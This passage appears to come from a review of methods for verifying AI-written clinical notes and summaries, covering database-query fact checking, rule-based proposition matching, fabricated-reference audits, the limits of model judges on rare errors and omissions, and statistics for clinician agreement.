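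Even the string match can accept a misleading quotation. For example, a model could quote the guideline "Aspirin should not be given routinely to adults over 70" as "Aspirin should … be given routinely to adults over 70". The quotation passes because both pieces appear in the right order, and a judge given only the quotation can't detect the missing "not". Quotations with an ellipsis were rare in this test, at about 2% or less for every model except GPT-4.1 mini. A stricter program could reject them or show the judge the whole original sentence.

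A quotation can also be accurate but come from the wrong document. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026) lists fixed rules that test whether a cited source exists, belongs to the same patient and examination, and is the current version. Another rule rejects any claim about the status of a report or event if nobody has defined a check for it. A separate group of checks covers a statement's strength, negation and timing, because a program can't read these from a document's label.

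### Turning a claim into a database query

Much of a hospital record is in tables of drugs, test results and vital signs, which a program can search directly. *DOSSIER* (Zhang, Nagesh and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that turns a claim into a query in SQL, the standard language for searching databases. For the claim "patient was given a vasodilator at least twice", software first matches "vasodilator" to a standard medical code. A language model then writes the query and specifies how many results would make the claim true (here, two or more). The model receives the claim, the codes and the column headings, but never the patient's data.

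The hospital's own computer runs the query. The medication table may list nitroprusside without identifying it as a vasodilator, so the query also searches a database of general medical facts that links the two. If the query finds two doses, DOSSIER returns "True" and shows the rows. If it finds one, DOSSIER returns "False". If it finds none, DOSSIER returns "Not Enough Information", because staff may have given a drug without recording it. DOSSIER also returns "Not Enough Information" when a query fails to run, so a clinician can't tell from the label alone whether the record contained no matching doses or the query failed.

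The researchers tested DOSSIER on 4,250 claims about 100 hospital admissions that included intensive care. They generated the claims from 20 templates and wrote a query by hand for each template to establish the correct answers. DOSSIER's accuracy with Claude 2, a 2023 model, ranged from 69% to 84% depending on the kind of claim. The correct answer for half of the claims was "Not Enough Information", so a system that always gave that answer would score 50%.

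DOSSIER scored 75.1% on claims that needed two tables and outside medical knowledge. Without the medical codes and the database of facts, it scored 55.0%. The researchers also examined 100 correct "True" or "False" answers and found that the rows supported every one.

DOSSIER's errors usually arose in translating the claim into a query. In a sample of 50 errors, the software had missed a medical term in 34% and the query contained a logical error in 22%. One query looked for heart rates of 142 or more when the claim was about rates below 142. Rewording also reduced accuracy, from 79.4% to 73.8% on 500 claims that a model had paraphrased. Newer models probably write better queries, but DOSSIER still could not check a claim against free-text notes. If the knee patient had bought the ibuprofen in a shop, the medication table might have no row for it.

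Tables and notes also disagree in ordinary hospital records. In *Towards Error-Free EHRs*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared 105 notes with the same patients' tables. The notes came from a database covering 2001 to 2012, before language models wrote such notes. Of 8,042 items in the notes, 2,195 (27%) lacked support in the tables, and the share was 42% in discharge summaries. A checker that treated every mismatch as an AI error would therefore flag many items even in notes written by people.

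Finding the right rows is often harder than comparing values:

- A note may interpret a measurement, whereas the table contains only the number.
- A note may describe a trend or connect two events, so the checker needs several rows from different times.
- Notes include past illnesses and future plans, while the tables usually cover only the current stay.
- The same finding can be in different places. "No rash" might match an entry of "none" under "Rash" or "intact" under "Skin integrity".

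Kwon and colleagues built a checker in which a language model searches the tables with special tools and decides whether each item agrees with them. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it found and correctly classified 77% of the items in discharge summaries under the more lenient scoring. An earlier query-writing system, CheckEHR, scored 49% with the same model. The most common error was stopping the search too early. *EHRCon* (2024), the paper that introduced CheckEHR, reports that a model converting notes into table form sometimes added units of measurement that the notes didn't contain, so the checker itself introduced unsupported details.

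### Comparing claims by rule

Other checkers don't use generative language models. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation* (Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that converts each statement in a summary and in the patient's record into a proposition with four fields: entity, attribute, value and time. The entity might be a drug and the attribute its dosage. Software that recognises medical terms finds the entity, and cue phrases such as "started on" help identify the attribute. An embedding model then pairs each proposition from the summary with the most similar one from the record, and fixed rules compare the two.

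The system works on hospital records, but the same method can be applied to the ibuprofen claim and the telephone call:

| Field | Knee note | Telephone call | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | Ibuprofen | Ibuprofen | Same |
| Attribute | Dosage | Dosage | Same |
| Value | 400 mg, three times daily | 400 mg, one tablet | Different |
| Time | Ongoing | Yesterday | Different |

The numerical rule marks a claim "Not Supported" if the entity and attribute match but the value doesn't. This works only if the program fills in the fields correctly. If it recorded the value as "400 mg" for both the claim and the source and lost the frequency, the claim would pass even if its frequency was wrong. If the patient had mentioned two 200 mg tablets, a strict comparison would reject a correct 400 mg dose unless the program could add the two doses.

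The four fields also don't record how certain an observation is or who made it, so "Perhaps some swelling, according to the patient" and "mild swelling, according to the clinician" could become nearly identical propositions. The program would also pair the allergy line with the closest statement in the call, however irrelevant. Zeba and colleagues expect later rules to reject such matches, but several of those rules apply only when both propositions are about the same thing.

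Five other rules look for these problems:

- **Negation:** the summary reports an event that the record denies, or the reverse.
- **Time order:** the summary puts events in a different order from the record.
- **Incompatible states:** the summary has a patient on a breathing tube and breathing unaided at the same time.
- **Implication:** the summary gives a diagnosis without the expected treatment, such as pneumonia without antibiotics.
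- **Presence:** the summary leaves out an important diagnosis, treatment or event.

The implication rule can label a correct diagnosis "Not Supported" because the treatment is missing. The label may be a useful warning, but it treats an omission as an unsupported statement.

Zeba and colleagues tested the program on 3,786 propositions from 104 summaries and report a precision of 89% and a recall of 82% for identifying supported propositions. It was less good at finding unsupported ones. The published figures imply that 944 propositions were unsupported, of which the program flagged 656 (69%) and missed 288. It also flagged 502 supported propositions, so about 43% of its flags were false alarms. Its overall accuracy was 79.1%, whereas labelling every proposition "Supported" would have scored 75.1%.

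Clinicians reviewed the extracted propositions in this study, so fully automatic use might give worse results. In the paper's test of the individual rules, removing any rule reportedly reduced the share of supported propositions that the program accepted. This is puzzling because a proposition has to pass every rule, so removing one should leave that share unchanged or increase it.

In the paper, the new program also ranks just above DOSSIER, at 79.1% to 78.6%. This comparison means little, because DOSSIER was scored on template claims about tables and the new program on statements from discharge summaries.

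### References that do not exist

When a model supports an answer with a journal article, the simplest check is whether the article exists. In *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, Seifi and Seyfi (2026) asked each of three models for 10 recent references on each of 10 topics in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and similar conditions. They turned off web search and told the models not to fabricate references. Two experts checked all 300 references without knowing which model had produced each one.

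| Model | References with any inaccuracy | References matching no publication |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23% | 8% |
| GPT-5.3 | 69% | 27% |
| Grok-4 | 73% | 50% |
| All three | 55.0% | 28.3% |

The wider count includes small mistakes, such as a misspelled author's name or a wrong page number, which may still let a reader find the article. The 85 references that matched no publication are more serious because there is no evidence behind them. Many had plausible authors, a real journal's name, and complete volume and page numbers.

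The experts searched PubMed, Google Scholar and CrossRef, a registry of publications, and followed any DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers assign to an article. Three of the 85 fabricated references had a working DOI, so following it isn't enough by itself. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes an early example in which ChatGPT invented five titles and gave them PubMed numbers that belonged to unrelated papers. A checker therefore has to compare the title, authors, journal and year with those of the article that the identifier leads to, or search for the title if there is no identifier.

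A failed search doesn't prove fabrication, because databases are incomplete and software can misread a reference. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) searched two large databases for millions of references by title and matched 95.1% of them. It estimated the number of hallucinated references from the rise in unmatched ones since language models came into use, rather than counting every unmatched reference as fabricated. False alarms matter more when someone acts on an individual result. According to *HALLMARK* (2026), the machine-learning conference ICLR used an automatic reference checker in 2026 and reported a significant false-positive rate.

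Some references are too vague to look up. In *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* (2026), 34 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 40 citations mentioned guidelines without enough detail to identify a document. Reviewers could verify all 47 citations from OpenEvidence, a medical question-answering tool, but judged 13 of DeepSeek's 39 to be fabricated. They counted any specific article they couldn't find as fabricated, so that figure may be slightly too high.

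Web search probably makes a large difference to how often chatbots fabricate references. Sidhu, Selvamogan and Boddy (2026), in *Trust, truth and transparency*, checked 1,249 references from nine chatbots answering common questions about surgery. Five chatbots fabricated none, while the worst, Grok 3, fabricated 34%. Grok 4 fabricated none of its about 180 references, although half of its references in the neurocritical care test matched no publication. The surgical questions were easier and many of the references were to web pages, so search may not explain the whole difference.

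When a tool cites only a fixed set of documents, as SmartGuideline does, a program can easily check that each cited document exists by comparing the citation with the list. But a real document may still not support the sentence that cites it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues describe an earlier audit, SourceCheckup, in which a model rated at least half of the answers to medical questions as not fully supported by the web sources they cited.

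## Where model judges go wrong

Fixed rules can't determine whether a passage supports a statement, so developers often use a model judge, which is a language model told to assess text, usually written by another model. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of the practice, attributes its appeal mainly to the fact that a judge can score far more clinical text than clinicians have time to read. But a judge that looks accurate in a test can still raise mostly false alarms in use, and judges are much worse at detecting some kinds of error than others.

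### Rare errors and false alarms

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% reads 1,000 sentences from AI-written notes, and 15 of them are unsupported. That rate is close to the 1.47% that Fox and colleagues quote from Asgari and colleagues' study of almost 13,000 sentences. The judge catches 90% of the 15 unsupported sentences, which is 13 or 14. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 985 supported sentences, which is about 49, so only about one flag in five is right.

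The share of correct flags depends heavily on how common errors are. Each row below assumes a sensitivity of 90%:

| Unsupported sentences per 1,000 | Specificity | Errors caught | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 95% | 13.5 | 49 | 22% |
| 15 | 99% | 13.5 | 10 | 58% |
| 150 | 95% | 135 | 43 | 76% |
| 500 | 95% | 450 | 25 | 95% |

The last row resembles a test in which researchers plant an error in half of the sentences. The same judge would look excellent in that test, but its false alarms would make it tiresome to use on a ward. Better sensitivity would hardly help with this problem. In the first row, even a judge that caught all 15 errors would be right in only 23% of its flags.

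Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model*, found an even lower share of confirmed flags in 1,000 radiology reports from an American hospital database. They asked o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, to find errors such as contradictions between parts of a report. With a single prompt, it flagged 191 reports, and physicians confirmed an error in 12 of them (6.3%). Some of the false alarms were trivial. In one report, the model mistook two legitimate dates of earlier scans for a contradiction.

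The researchers then added two steps. A small, cheap model first removed headers and other material outside the findings and conclusions, and o3 re-examined each suspected error in a separate prompt. False alarms fell from 179 to 74, and confirmed errors rose slightly, to 14. Even so, about five flags in six were wrong. In about half of a sample of the remaining false alarms, the report had stated the same finding in different words. Physicians reviewed only the flagged reports, so the number of errors the model missed is unknown.

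A judge's sensitivity is also hard to measure when errors are rare. If a judge caught 13 of the 15 errors in the example, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from about 62% to 96%. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) describes two sets of answers, 120 and 90, prepared for clinicians to review. Together they contained too few unsafe answers to estimate the judge's sensitivity, so the researchers added 72 answers chosen to include more unsafe ones. This is sensible, but the share of flags that are correct in such a set doesn't apply to ordinary text.

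### The Philips trial

The MHRA, the UK regulator, examined a model judge in its AI Airlock pilot, in which it and manufacturers test AI medical devices together to find gaps in the rules. Its *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) describes a trial with Philips, whose AutoImpression software drafts the "impression", the concluding summary of a radiology report. The software was then at an early stage of development. Philips had a language model write 4,000 synthetic radiology reports for testing such software. Radiologists could not score so much text, so a model judge scored the impressions and people checked a sample.

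The judge gave each impression separate scores from 0 to 10 for accuracy, clarity, completeness (whether it included everything important) and groundedness (whether the findings supported what it contained). It also gave written reasons for the scores.

Philips prepared three tests of the judge itself:

- **Planted errors.** Staff made five kinds of clinically relevant change to 20 real and 20 synthetic reports, such as swapping left and right or one organ for another. This produced 200 altered reports, whose errors the judge should have noticed.
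- **Harmless edits.** They made five altered versions of each of 20 sampled reports, with small changes that the judge should have ignored.
- **Repeated runs.** They ran the same prompt ten times for each evaluation and calculated the standard deviation of the results.

The published case study gives no detection rate for the planted errors, no result for the harmless edits and no figure for the variation between runs, so it doesn't show whether the judge could find a swapped organ or give a stable score. Some of the edits meant to be harmless changed only a character or two, but others changed the organ, the side of the body or the patient's gender, and flagging those would have been correct.

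The results that the MHRA does report come from two radiologists, who reviewed 70 pairs of reports and impressions. For each of the judge's scores, they recorded whether they agreed with it:

| Score | Radiologist 1 agreed | Radiologist 2 agreed | Total out of 140 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 63 | 54 | 117 (84%) |
| Groundedness | 53 | 56 | 109 (78%) |
| Accuracy | 52 | 53 | 105 (75%) |
| Completeness | 46 | 45 | 91 (65%) |

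These figures probably overstate how closely the judge agrees with the radiologists, because it's easier to accept a score than to arrive at the same one independently. A radiologist who would have given an 8 may see no reason to reject a 9, and the judge gave many high scores such as 9. The radiologists also gave the impressions their own scores from 0 to 10. Agreement between those scores and the judge's was only fair for the first radiologist and ranged from fair to good for the second.

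The judge and the radiologists disagreed partly because the judge confused two of its criteria, grounding and completeness. If a report described a broken rib and a lung nodule but the impression mentioned only the rib, the radiologists would consider the impression grounded but incomplete. The judge tended to mark such an impression down for grounding too, so a developer who saw the low score might look for an invented statement that wasn't there. The MHRA recommends clearer definitions, but the judge's instructions already defined the two criteria separately, so better wording may not be enough.

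The judge also gave higher scores to impressions that contained recommendations, whether or not the recommendations were appropriate. The radiologists found some of them useful, but thought that others, such as advice to operate, went beyond what a radiologist would normally suggest. The model that wrote the impressions had been told to include follow-up actions, so the judge was rewarding the model for something it had been instructed to produce. The MHRA uses "circularity" for the broader danger that a judge will share the writing model's errors and biases, and so reinforce them instead of catching them.

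The radiologists were not a reliable standard either. Their own scores for the 70 pairs showed only "fair" agreement by weighted kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance and gives partial credit for close scores. In a separate task, two radiologists compared 20 real reports with their synthetic versions and rated the quality of each. Their ratings correlated significantly only on how professional the language of the real reports was, and that correlation was negative (−0.52), so reports that one radiologist rated highly tended to get low ratings from the other. The MHRA suggests that the sample was too small or that the raters had too little training. Because the radiologists' scores were inconsistent, some of their disagreement with the judge may not reflect errors by the judge.

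### One verdict for a whole summary

*Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge* (Borisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) used more judges and a larger group of experts. Six language models summarised the Russian-language records of 30 patients who had had an abdominal CT scan, which gave 180 summaries. Eighteen radiologists, in groups of three, agreed on scores for each summary. Six medium-sized open models then acted as judges and scored the same summaries.

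The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1. The best judge reached 0.76 for relevance. The six judges scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on whether a summary contained a hallucination, which the researchers defined as information that isn't in the record or a false interpretation of it. A longer prompt that explained the two possible answers raised agreement for three models and lowered it for the other three.

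These results are worse than they look, because Kendall's W is about 0.5, not 0, for two unrelated sets of scores. The study appears to compare each judge with the radiologists' agreed score. If so, a W of 0.76 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5, and 0.55 to only about 0.1. Most of the judges' verdicts on hallucinations would then be no closer to the radiologists' than expected by chance.

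The judges missed some unsupported statements and flagged some supported ones. One summary added alcohol abuse to the history of a heavy smoker whose record didn't mention alcohol, and the judge flagged nothing. Another judge wrongly flagged a chest X-ray dated 4 April 2025 as missing from the record. But a judge correctly flagged a cough and a fever in the summary for a patient with abdominal pain. The summarising model had apparently taken these symptoms from a COVID infection the year before.

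Numerical scores were also unreliable. One judge rated the completeness of the same summary 3 out of 4, 4 out of 5 and 6 out of 7, but only 4 out of 10, even though it listed the same defects each time.

Borisov and colleagues advise against using model judges to search for hallucinations. That conclusion is too broad for their experiment, which is better evidence against asking a medium-sized model for one overall verdict. Each judge had to give a single yes-or-no answer on a whole summary of a record of 2,000 to 4,600 words. *VeriFact*, which gives a larger model one claim at a time with the relevant facts, agreed with clinicians much more often.

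### Judges and missing information

A judge can compare "three times daily" in the knee note with the transcript, but if the note had left out the swelling, there would be no words to compare. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, published in August 2026, Fox and colleagues measured how much this matters. They work for Composo, which sells AI evaluation tools, and one of the methods they recommend is their own.

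The researchers needed notes with known errors. They couldn't use clinicians' notes as written, because all 98 they audited from two public collections differed materially from the matching transcripts. They therefore used models to list the facts in each transcript and correct the notes to match. To create each error, they removed, added or altered one fact. The main test contained 293 notes with an omission, 202 with added or altered content, and 112 intact notes for comparison.

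The eight judge designs differed in three ways. Some checked only whether the transcript supported the note, while others also checked whether anything important was missing. Some answered yes or no, and others gave a score from 0 to 10. Each judge answered either once or eight times, with the eight answers combined.

In the table, the two "ranking" columns show how often a judge rated the flawed note below its intact version, with ties counting as half. Random guessing would score 0.5. The last two columns show how often the judge flagged a note when given only that note.

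| Judge checked | Answer | Times asked | Ranking, added or altered content | Ranking, omissions | Notes with omissions flagged | Intact notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Yes/no | 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support | Yes/no | 8 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Support | Score | 1 | 0.91 | 0.55 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Support | Score | 8 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
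| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Support and completeness | Score | 1 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Support and completeness | Score | 8 | 0.94 | 0.63 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

The first four designs scored low on omissions, as expected, because they were not told to look for them. The other four were told to look for omissions but reached only 0.54 to 0.63. Two of these flagged about 40% of the notes with omissions, but also about a third of the intact notes. The judges gave the same verdict on the same note across runs 93.2% of the time, so most of their mistakes recurred from run to run.

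Fox and colleagues think the question "Is anything missing?" gives the judge nothing to check. They cite AbsenceBench, a 2025 test outside medicine in which models compared an original document with an edited version. The models found insertions easily but did far worse on deletions. AbsenceBench's authors attribute this to language models' reliance on attention to words in the text, since a deletion leaves no words to attend to. People may not have the same weakness. In an earlier study of AI-drafted messages to patients, physicians caught about a quarter to a third of planted omissions, roughly their rate for other errors.

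All eight designs used one model from OpenAI's GPT family. When the researchers tried two of the designs with a Google Gemini model, they found the same gap between detecting added content and detecting omissions. But with Gemini, one design found about a fifth of the omissions and flagged fewer than 4% of intact notes, so the choice of model makes some difference.

An independent group at Johns Hopkins University found a similar weakness in judges of chatbot answers to patients. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested three models with several scoring guides. The probability that a judge would rate an incomplete answer below a complete one ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, where 0.5 is again chance. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all the answers. Adding examples to the prompt made the judges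 flag more answers but did not make them better at telling incomplete answers from complete ones.

A judge could reach the correct verdict for the wrong reason. When a judge and a clinician both considered an answer incomplete, they fully agreed on what was missing in only about a quarter of cases. That figure is approximate because another language model compared the explanations. For one answer about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician called for a warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, whereas the judge called for advice on when to stop exercising and seek care. A system that rewrote the answer to satisfy the judge would leave out the clinician's warning.

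### Listing the facts first

Fox and colleagues tried several ways to improve the judges without changing the basic task. The prompt for their company's own judge included an instruction that omissions were not errors. Deleting that instruction did not help. Replacing it with an instruction to report omissions raised detection from 16.4% to 25.6%, but the judge still flagged 12.1% of intact notes. Software that repeatedly rewrote the prompt and kept the better versions did not improve performance on new notes when the judge had to answer without extended reasoning.

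Detection improved when the judge had specific facts to look for. The researchers' own system works in four steps:

1. A model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note.
2. A second model removes weak or duplicate facts and grades the rest by severity.
3. The judge looks for each fact in the note and decides whether it is there.
4. A fixed rule flags the note if any fact graded critical is absent.

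For the knee call, the list would include the patient's remark about possible swelling. The judge would then answer a direct question, "Does the note record possible swelling?", instead of having to notice the omission on its own. This is much like checking a claim against its source, except that the claim comes from the transcript and the judge searches the note.

The four-step system caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and flagged 2.7% of the intact ones. A second method had the judge list the facts and check them in a single answer, using one of the prompts that the optimisation software had written. When allowed extended reasoning, it caught 36.9% and flagged 6.2% of intact notes. It cost about 5 cents a note, compared with 45 cents for the four-step system, but it returned only a score, while the four-step system named the missing fact.

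Giving the judge a list of facts accounts for only part of the improvement. On a smaller set of notes, an ordinary judge's ranking score for omissions was 0.57. It rose to 0.63 when the judge received a list but still gave one overall score. A simpler version of the system, which gave a separate verdict on each fact, reached 0.79. Extended reasoning without a list raised the ordinary judge's score to 0.67.

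Separate verdicts on each fact help because an overall score can hide a single omission. Of about 38 facts to check, intact notes contained 95.3% on average and notes with an omission contained 92.9%, a difference too small for a reliable threshold. When the researchers averaged the verdicts into a score, they caught 7.6% of the omissions at a false-alarm rate of 2.1%. When they applied the rule about critical facts to the same verdicts, they caught 20.6% at the same false-alarm rate.

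The four-step system is a poor check for invented content because adding an examination that never happened doesn't remove anything from the list of facts. A developer would need a separate judge for unsupported statements. Both methods also did poorly when the removed fact still appeared elsewhere in the note. Of 57 such notes, the four-step system flagged none and the single prompt flagged four. Some clinicians wouldn't call these omissions, but the remaining mention was usually under a different heading, where a hurried reader could miss it.

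The test may also favour the four-step system, because the researchers built the flawed notes from similar lists of facts. To check this, a physician reviewed ten notes on which the system and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which had given which verdict. The physician agreed with the system on all ten, but was one of the paper's authors.

The researchers then ran both methods on 261 notes from their audit of three commercial scribes. Of these, 87 had a confirmed omission and 174 had no confirmed error. The four-step system caught 51.7% of the notes with omissions but flagged 22.4% of the others. The single prompt caught 85.1% of the notes with omissions and flagged 44.2% of the others. After the researchers reset the single prompt's threshold for these notes, it caught 32.2% and flagged 5.2%.

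Some of these false alarms may be real omissions. In the audit, a strict panel of models upheld only about one in ten of the suspected errors it considered, so notes without a confirmed error could still have gaps. A more lenient instruction would have confirmed many more errors. If the audit's results are taken at face value, the figures show again that false alarms can outnumber correct flags when errors are rare. About 154 in every 1,000 notes in the audit had omissions. At that rate, the four-step system would correctly flag about 80 notes per 1,000 and wrongly flag about 190, so about three flags in ten would be right. The single prompt with its new threshold would correctly flag about 50 and wrongly flag about 44, but it would miss more than 100 notes with omissions.

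## Why clinical reviewers disagree and how disagreement is measured

Researchers usually test a checker by comparing its verdicts with those of clinicians, but clinicians who read the same text often disagree. The two radiologists in the Philips trial, for example, showed only fair agreement when they scored the same summaries. Such disagreement limits what any test of a checker can show, because no checker can agree with both clinicians when they contradict each other. Disagreement is also easy to misread, because the usual statistics can make agreement on the same set of verdicts look either excellent or poor.

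### Four figures for the same 1,000 sentences

Suppose two clinicians each read the same 1,000 sentences from AI-written notes and flag the ones they consider unsupported. Each flags 20, with 8 in common.

| | Second clinician flags | Second clinician passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First clinician flags | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| First clinician passes | 12 | 968 | 980 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

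Percentage agreement is the share of sentences on which they gave the same verdict:

Agreement = (both flag + both pass) ÷ all sentences = (8 + 968) ÷ 1,000 = 97.6%

Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

Kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The chance figure assumes that each clinician flags sentences at random but at their usual rate, which is 2% here. Both would then flag a sentence 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% of the time and both would pass it 0.98 × 0.98 = 96.04% of the time, so chance agreement is 96.08%. Kappa is (0.976 − 0.9608) ÷ (1 − 0.9608), or about 0.39. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By a common convention, 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair" and anything above 0.80 is "almost perfect".

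Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula with a different estimate of chance agreement. For two possible verdicts, chance agreement is 2 × p × (1 − p), where p is the average share of sentences that the reviewers flag. Here that is 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 3.92%, which gives an AC1 of about 0.98. AC1 assumes that reviewers guess only on hard cases, and therefore that guesswork can't explain much of the agreement when nearly all the verdicts are the same.

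The last figure leaves out the sentences that both clinicians passed. Agreement on flagged sentences is (2 × 8) ÷ (20 + 20) = 40%, so when one clinician flags a sentence, the other also flags it 40% of the time.

Two variations on the example show how differently these figures can change. In the first, the clinicians still flag 20 sentences each but have none in common. In the second, errors are so common that each clinician flags 500 sentences, with 488 in common.

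| | Original example | No flags in common | Half of sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | 97.6% | 96.0% | 97.6% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.39 | −0.02 | 0.95 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Agreement on flagged sentences | 40% | 0% | 97.6% |

Percentage agreement and AC1 barely change when the clinicians have no flags in common, because both depend mostly on the sentences nobody flagged. A high AC1 is therefore poor evidence that reviewers find the same errors.

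Kappa does fall to about zero in that case, but it also depends on how common the flags are. The original example and the last column both contain 24 disagreements, yet kappa is 0.39 in the first and 0.95 in the second. A kappa from a test with errors planted in half of the notes therefore isn't comparable with one from ordinary notes. In Fox and colleagues' study, two AI models reviewed suspected scribe errors and agreed on 86.2% of them, but kappa was only 0.44 because both models rejected most of the suspected errors.

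Agreement on flagged sentences doesn't correct for chance. Two reviewers who each flagged 90% of sentences at random would score about 90%. None of the four figures shows which reviewer is right. Readers can calculate all four figures if a study publishes the four counts in the first table.

### Looking up an answer and making a judgement

Clinicians agree closely when they can settle a question by looking something up. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases*, asked seven models to diagnose 67 difficult cases with digestive symptoms. Four physicians, working in two independent groups, then compared the 1,876 answers with the case records. They counted any invented detail, such as a symptom, test or past medication, as a hallucination.

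The two groups reached a kappa of 0.906. They initially disagreed on 81 answers (about 4%) and settled these by discussion. After discussion, they judged that 685 answers (37%) contained a hallucination, so the verdicts were balanced enough for kappa to be informative. The task was fairly easy because a typical case record was about a page long. Seifi and Seyfi's two experts, who looked up 300 references, had a similar kappa of 0.91.

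*Marking the Wrong Symptoms* (2026) compares a model judge with one physician on 500 answers, so its figures don't measure agreement between clinicians. Agreement still varied by type of question in a similar way, with a kappa of 0.75 for whether an answer contained fabricated entities and 0.42 for whether it misapplied terms. An exception was "confident errors", which presumably take some medical judgement to recognise but had a kappa of 0.76.

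Agreement is much lower when clinicians have to decide whether something counts as an error. Fox and colleagues cite a study by Bergman, Liu and colleagues (2026) in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged documentation errors were genuine. Their agreement, measured by AC1, was 0.24. If the verdicts were split about evenly between yes and no, two of them would have agreed about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

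This result isn't directly comparable with the AC1 of 0.98 in the worked example, because the ten clinicians saw only suspected errors, without the hundreds of plainly correct sentences that raise agreement in an ordinary note. But hospital staff do the same task whenever they are asked to confirm a checker's flags. Fox and colleagues conclude that there was no human consensus to use as ground truth, and they treat a physician's review of their results as a rough calibration rather than a gold standard.

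### Scores on a scale

Many studies ask reviewers for a score instead of a yes or no. Ordinary kappa treats a 4 and a 5 as complete disagreement, just like a 1 and a 5. Weighted kappa, which the Philips trial used, avoids this, so it suits answers that have a natural order:

Weighted kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

A weighted agreement statistic counts each disagreement in proportion to its weight. Linear weights equal the gap between the two scores, and quadratic weights equal the square of that gap. On a scale from 0 to 3, a three-point disagreement counts three times as much as a one-point disagreement with linear weights and nine times as much with quadratic weights. Labels such as Supported, Not Supported and Not Addressed have no natural order, so they need an unweighted statistic.

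Weighted kappa for quality scores measures agreement about overall quality, but a low value is sometimes mistaken for disagreement about hallucinations. *Prompt Architecture as a High-Impact Design Factor in Expert-Rated Clinical Documentation Quality* (Eceizabarrena-Matxinandiarena, Frutos-Reoyo and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which two physicians rated 80 discharge reports for Spanish rehabilitation patients, 60 written by a model and 20 by clinicians. They gave each report a single score from 0 (poor) to 3 (excellent), and their quadratic weighted kappa was 0.354. The score covered structure, accuracy, coherence, completeness and readability, so one physician could mark a report down for clumsy prose while the other rewarded its accuracy. With only 80 reports, the 95% confidence interval was wide, from 0.15 to 0.53.

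A third expert scored a report only if the first two differed by more than two points, which on this scale meant one physician gave 0 and the other gave 3. The researchers looked for hallucinations separately, by classifying individual phrases from 10 reports.

Scores can also bunch at the top of a scale. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer* (Wrenn, Behrens and colleagues, 2026), a model summarised 31 telephone calls in which doctors arranged to transfer patients with a suspected major heart attack. Two of seven resident physicians listened to each call and scored its summary from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including accuracy, thoroughness and freedom from hallucination.

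The two scores matched exactly in 62% of cases, but the average weighted kappa was only 0.19. About 75% of scores were 5s. Two residents who ignored the summaries and gave 5s at random at that rate would both give a 5 about 56% of the time, so 62% exact agreement is not impressive. The kappa is also imprecise, because no pair of residents shared more than two calls. Each pair's kappa came from 8 or 16 pairs of scores, and the results ranged from −0.23 to a perfect 1.

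Deschepper, Rogge and Colpaert (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters*, had the largest group of reviewers, 31 clinicians in Belgium, who all checked the same 30 summaries of discharge letters. For each summary, they answered 61 questions about layout, such as whether a section was present, and 33 about content. If they judged some content to be wrong, they had to say whether information was missing, irrelevant or hallucinated.

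The median number of clinicians who gave the same answer, out of 31, was 30 for layout questions and 26 for content questions. Agreement was lowest for medication, where typically 21 or 22 agreed on whether the content was correct. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two reviewers, was 0.221 for content overall and 0.235 for the hallucination label.

The same paper reports an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) of 0.945 for all questions, which it describes as high reliability. An ICC estimates how much of the variation in answers comes from real differences between the items rather than differences between reviewers. Deschepper and colleagues attribute the gap between this figure and the low kappas partly to the layout questions, which reviewers nearly always answered "yes".

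But an ICC can describe either one reviewer or the average of a whole group, and the published figures fit the second kind almost exactly. A standard formula gives the reliability of an average of k reviewers, where r is the reliability of one:

Reliability of the average = (k × r) ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The median kappa between two clinicians on all questions was 0.36. With 31 reviewers, the formula turns that into 0.95, close to the reported ICC of 0.945. For whether content was correct, Fleiss' kappa was 0.240, which the formula turns into 0.91, and the reported ICC was 0.908. Averaging over 31 people therefore appears to explain nearly all of the gap between kappa and ICC.

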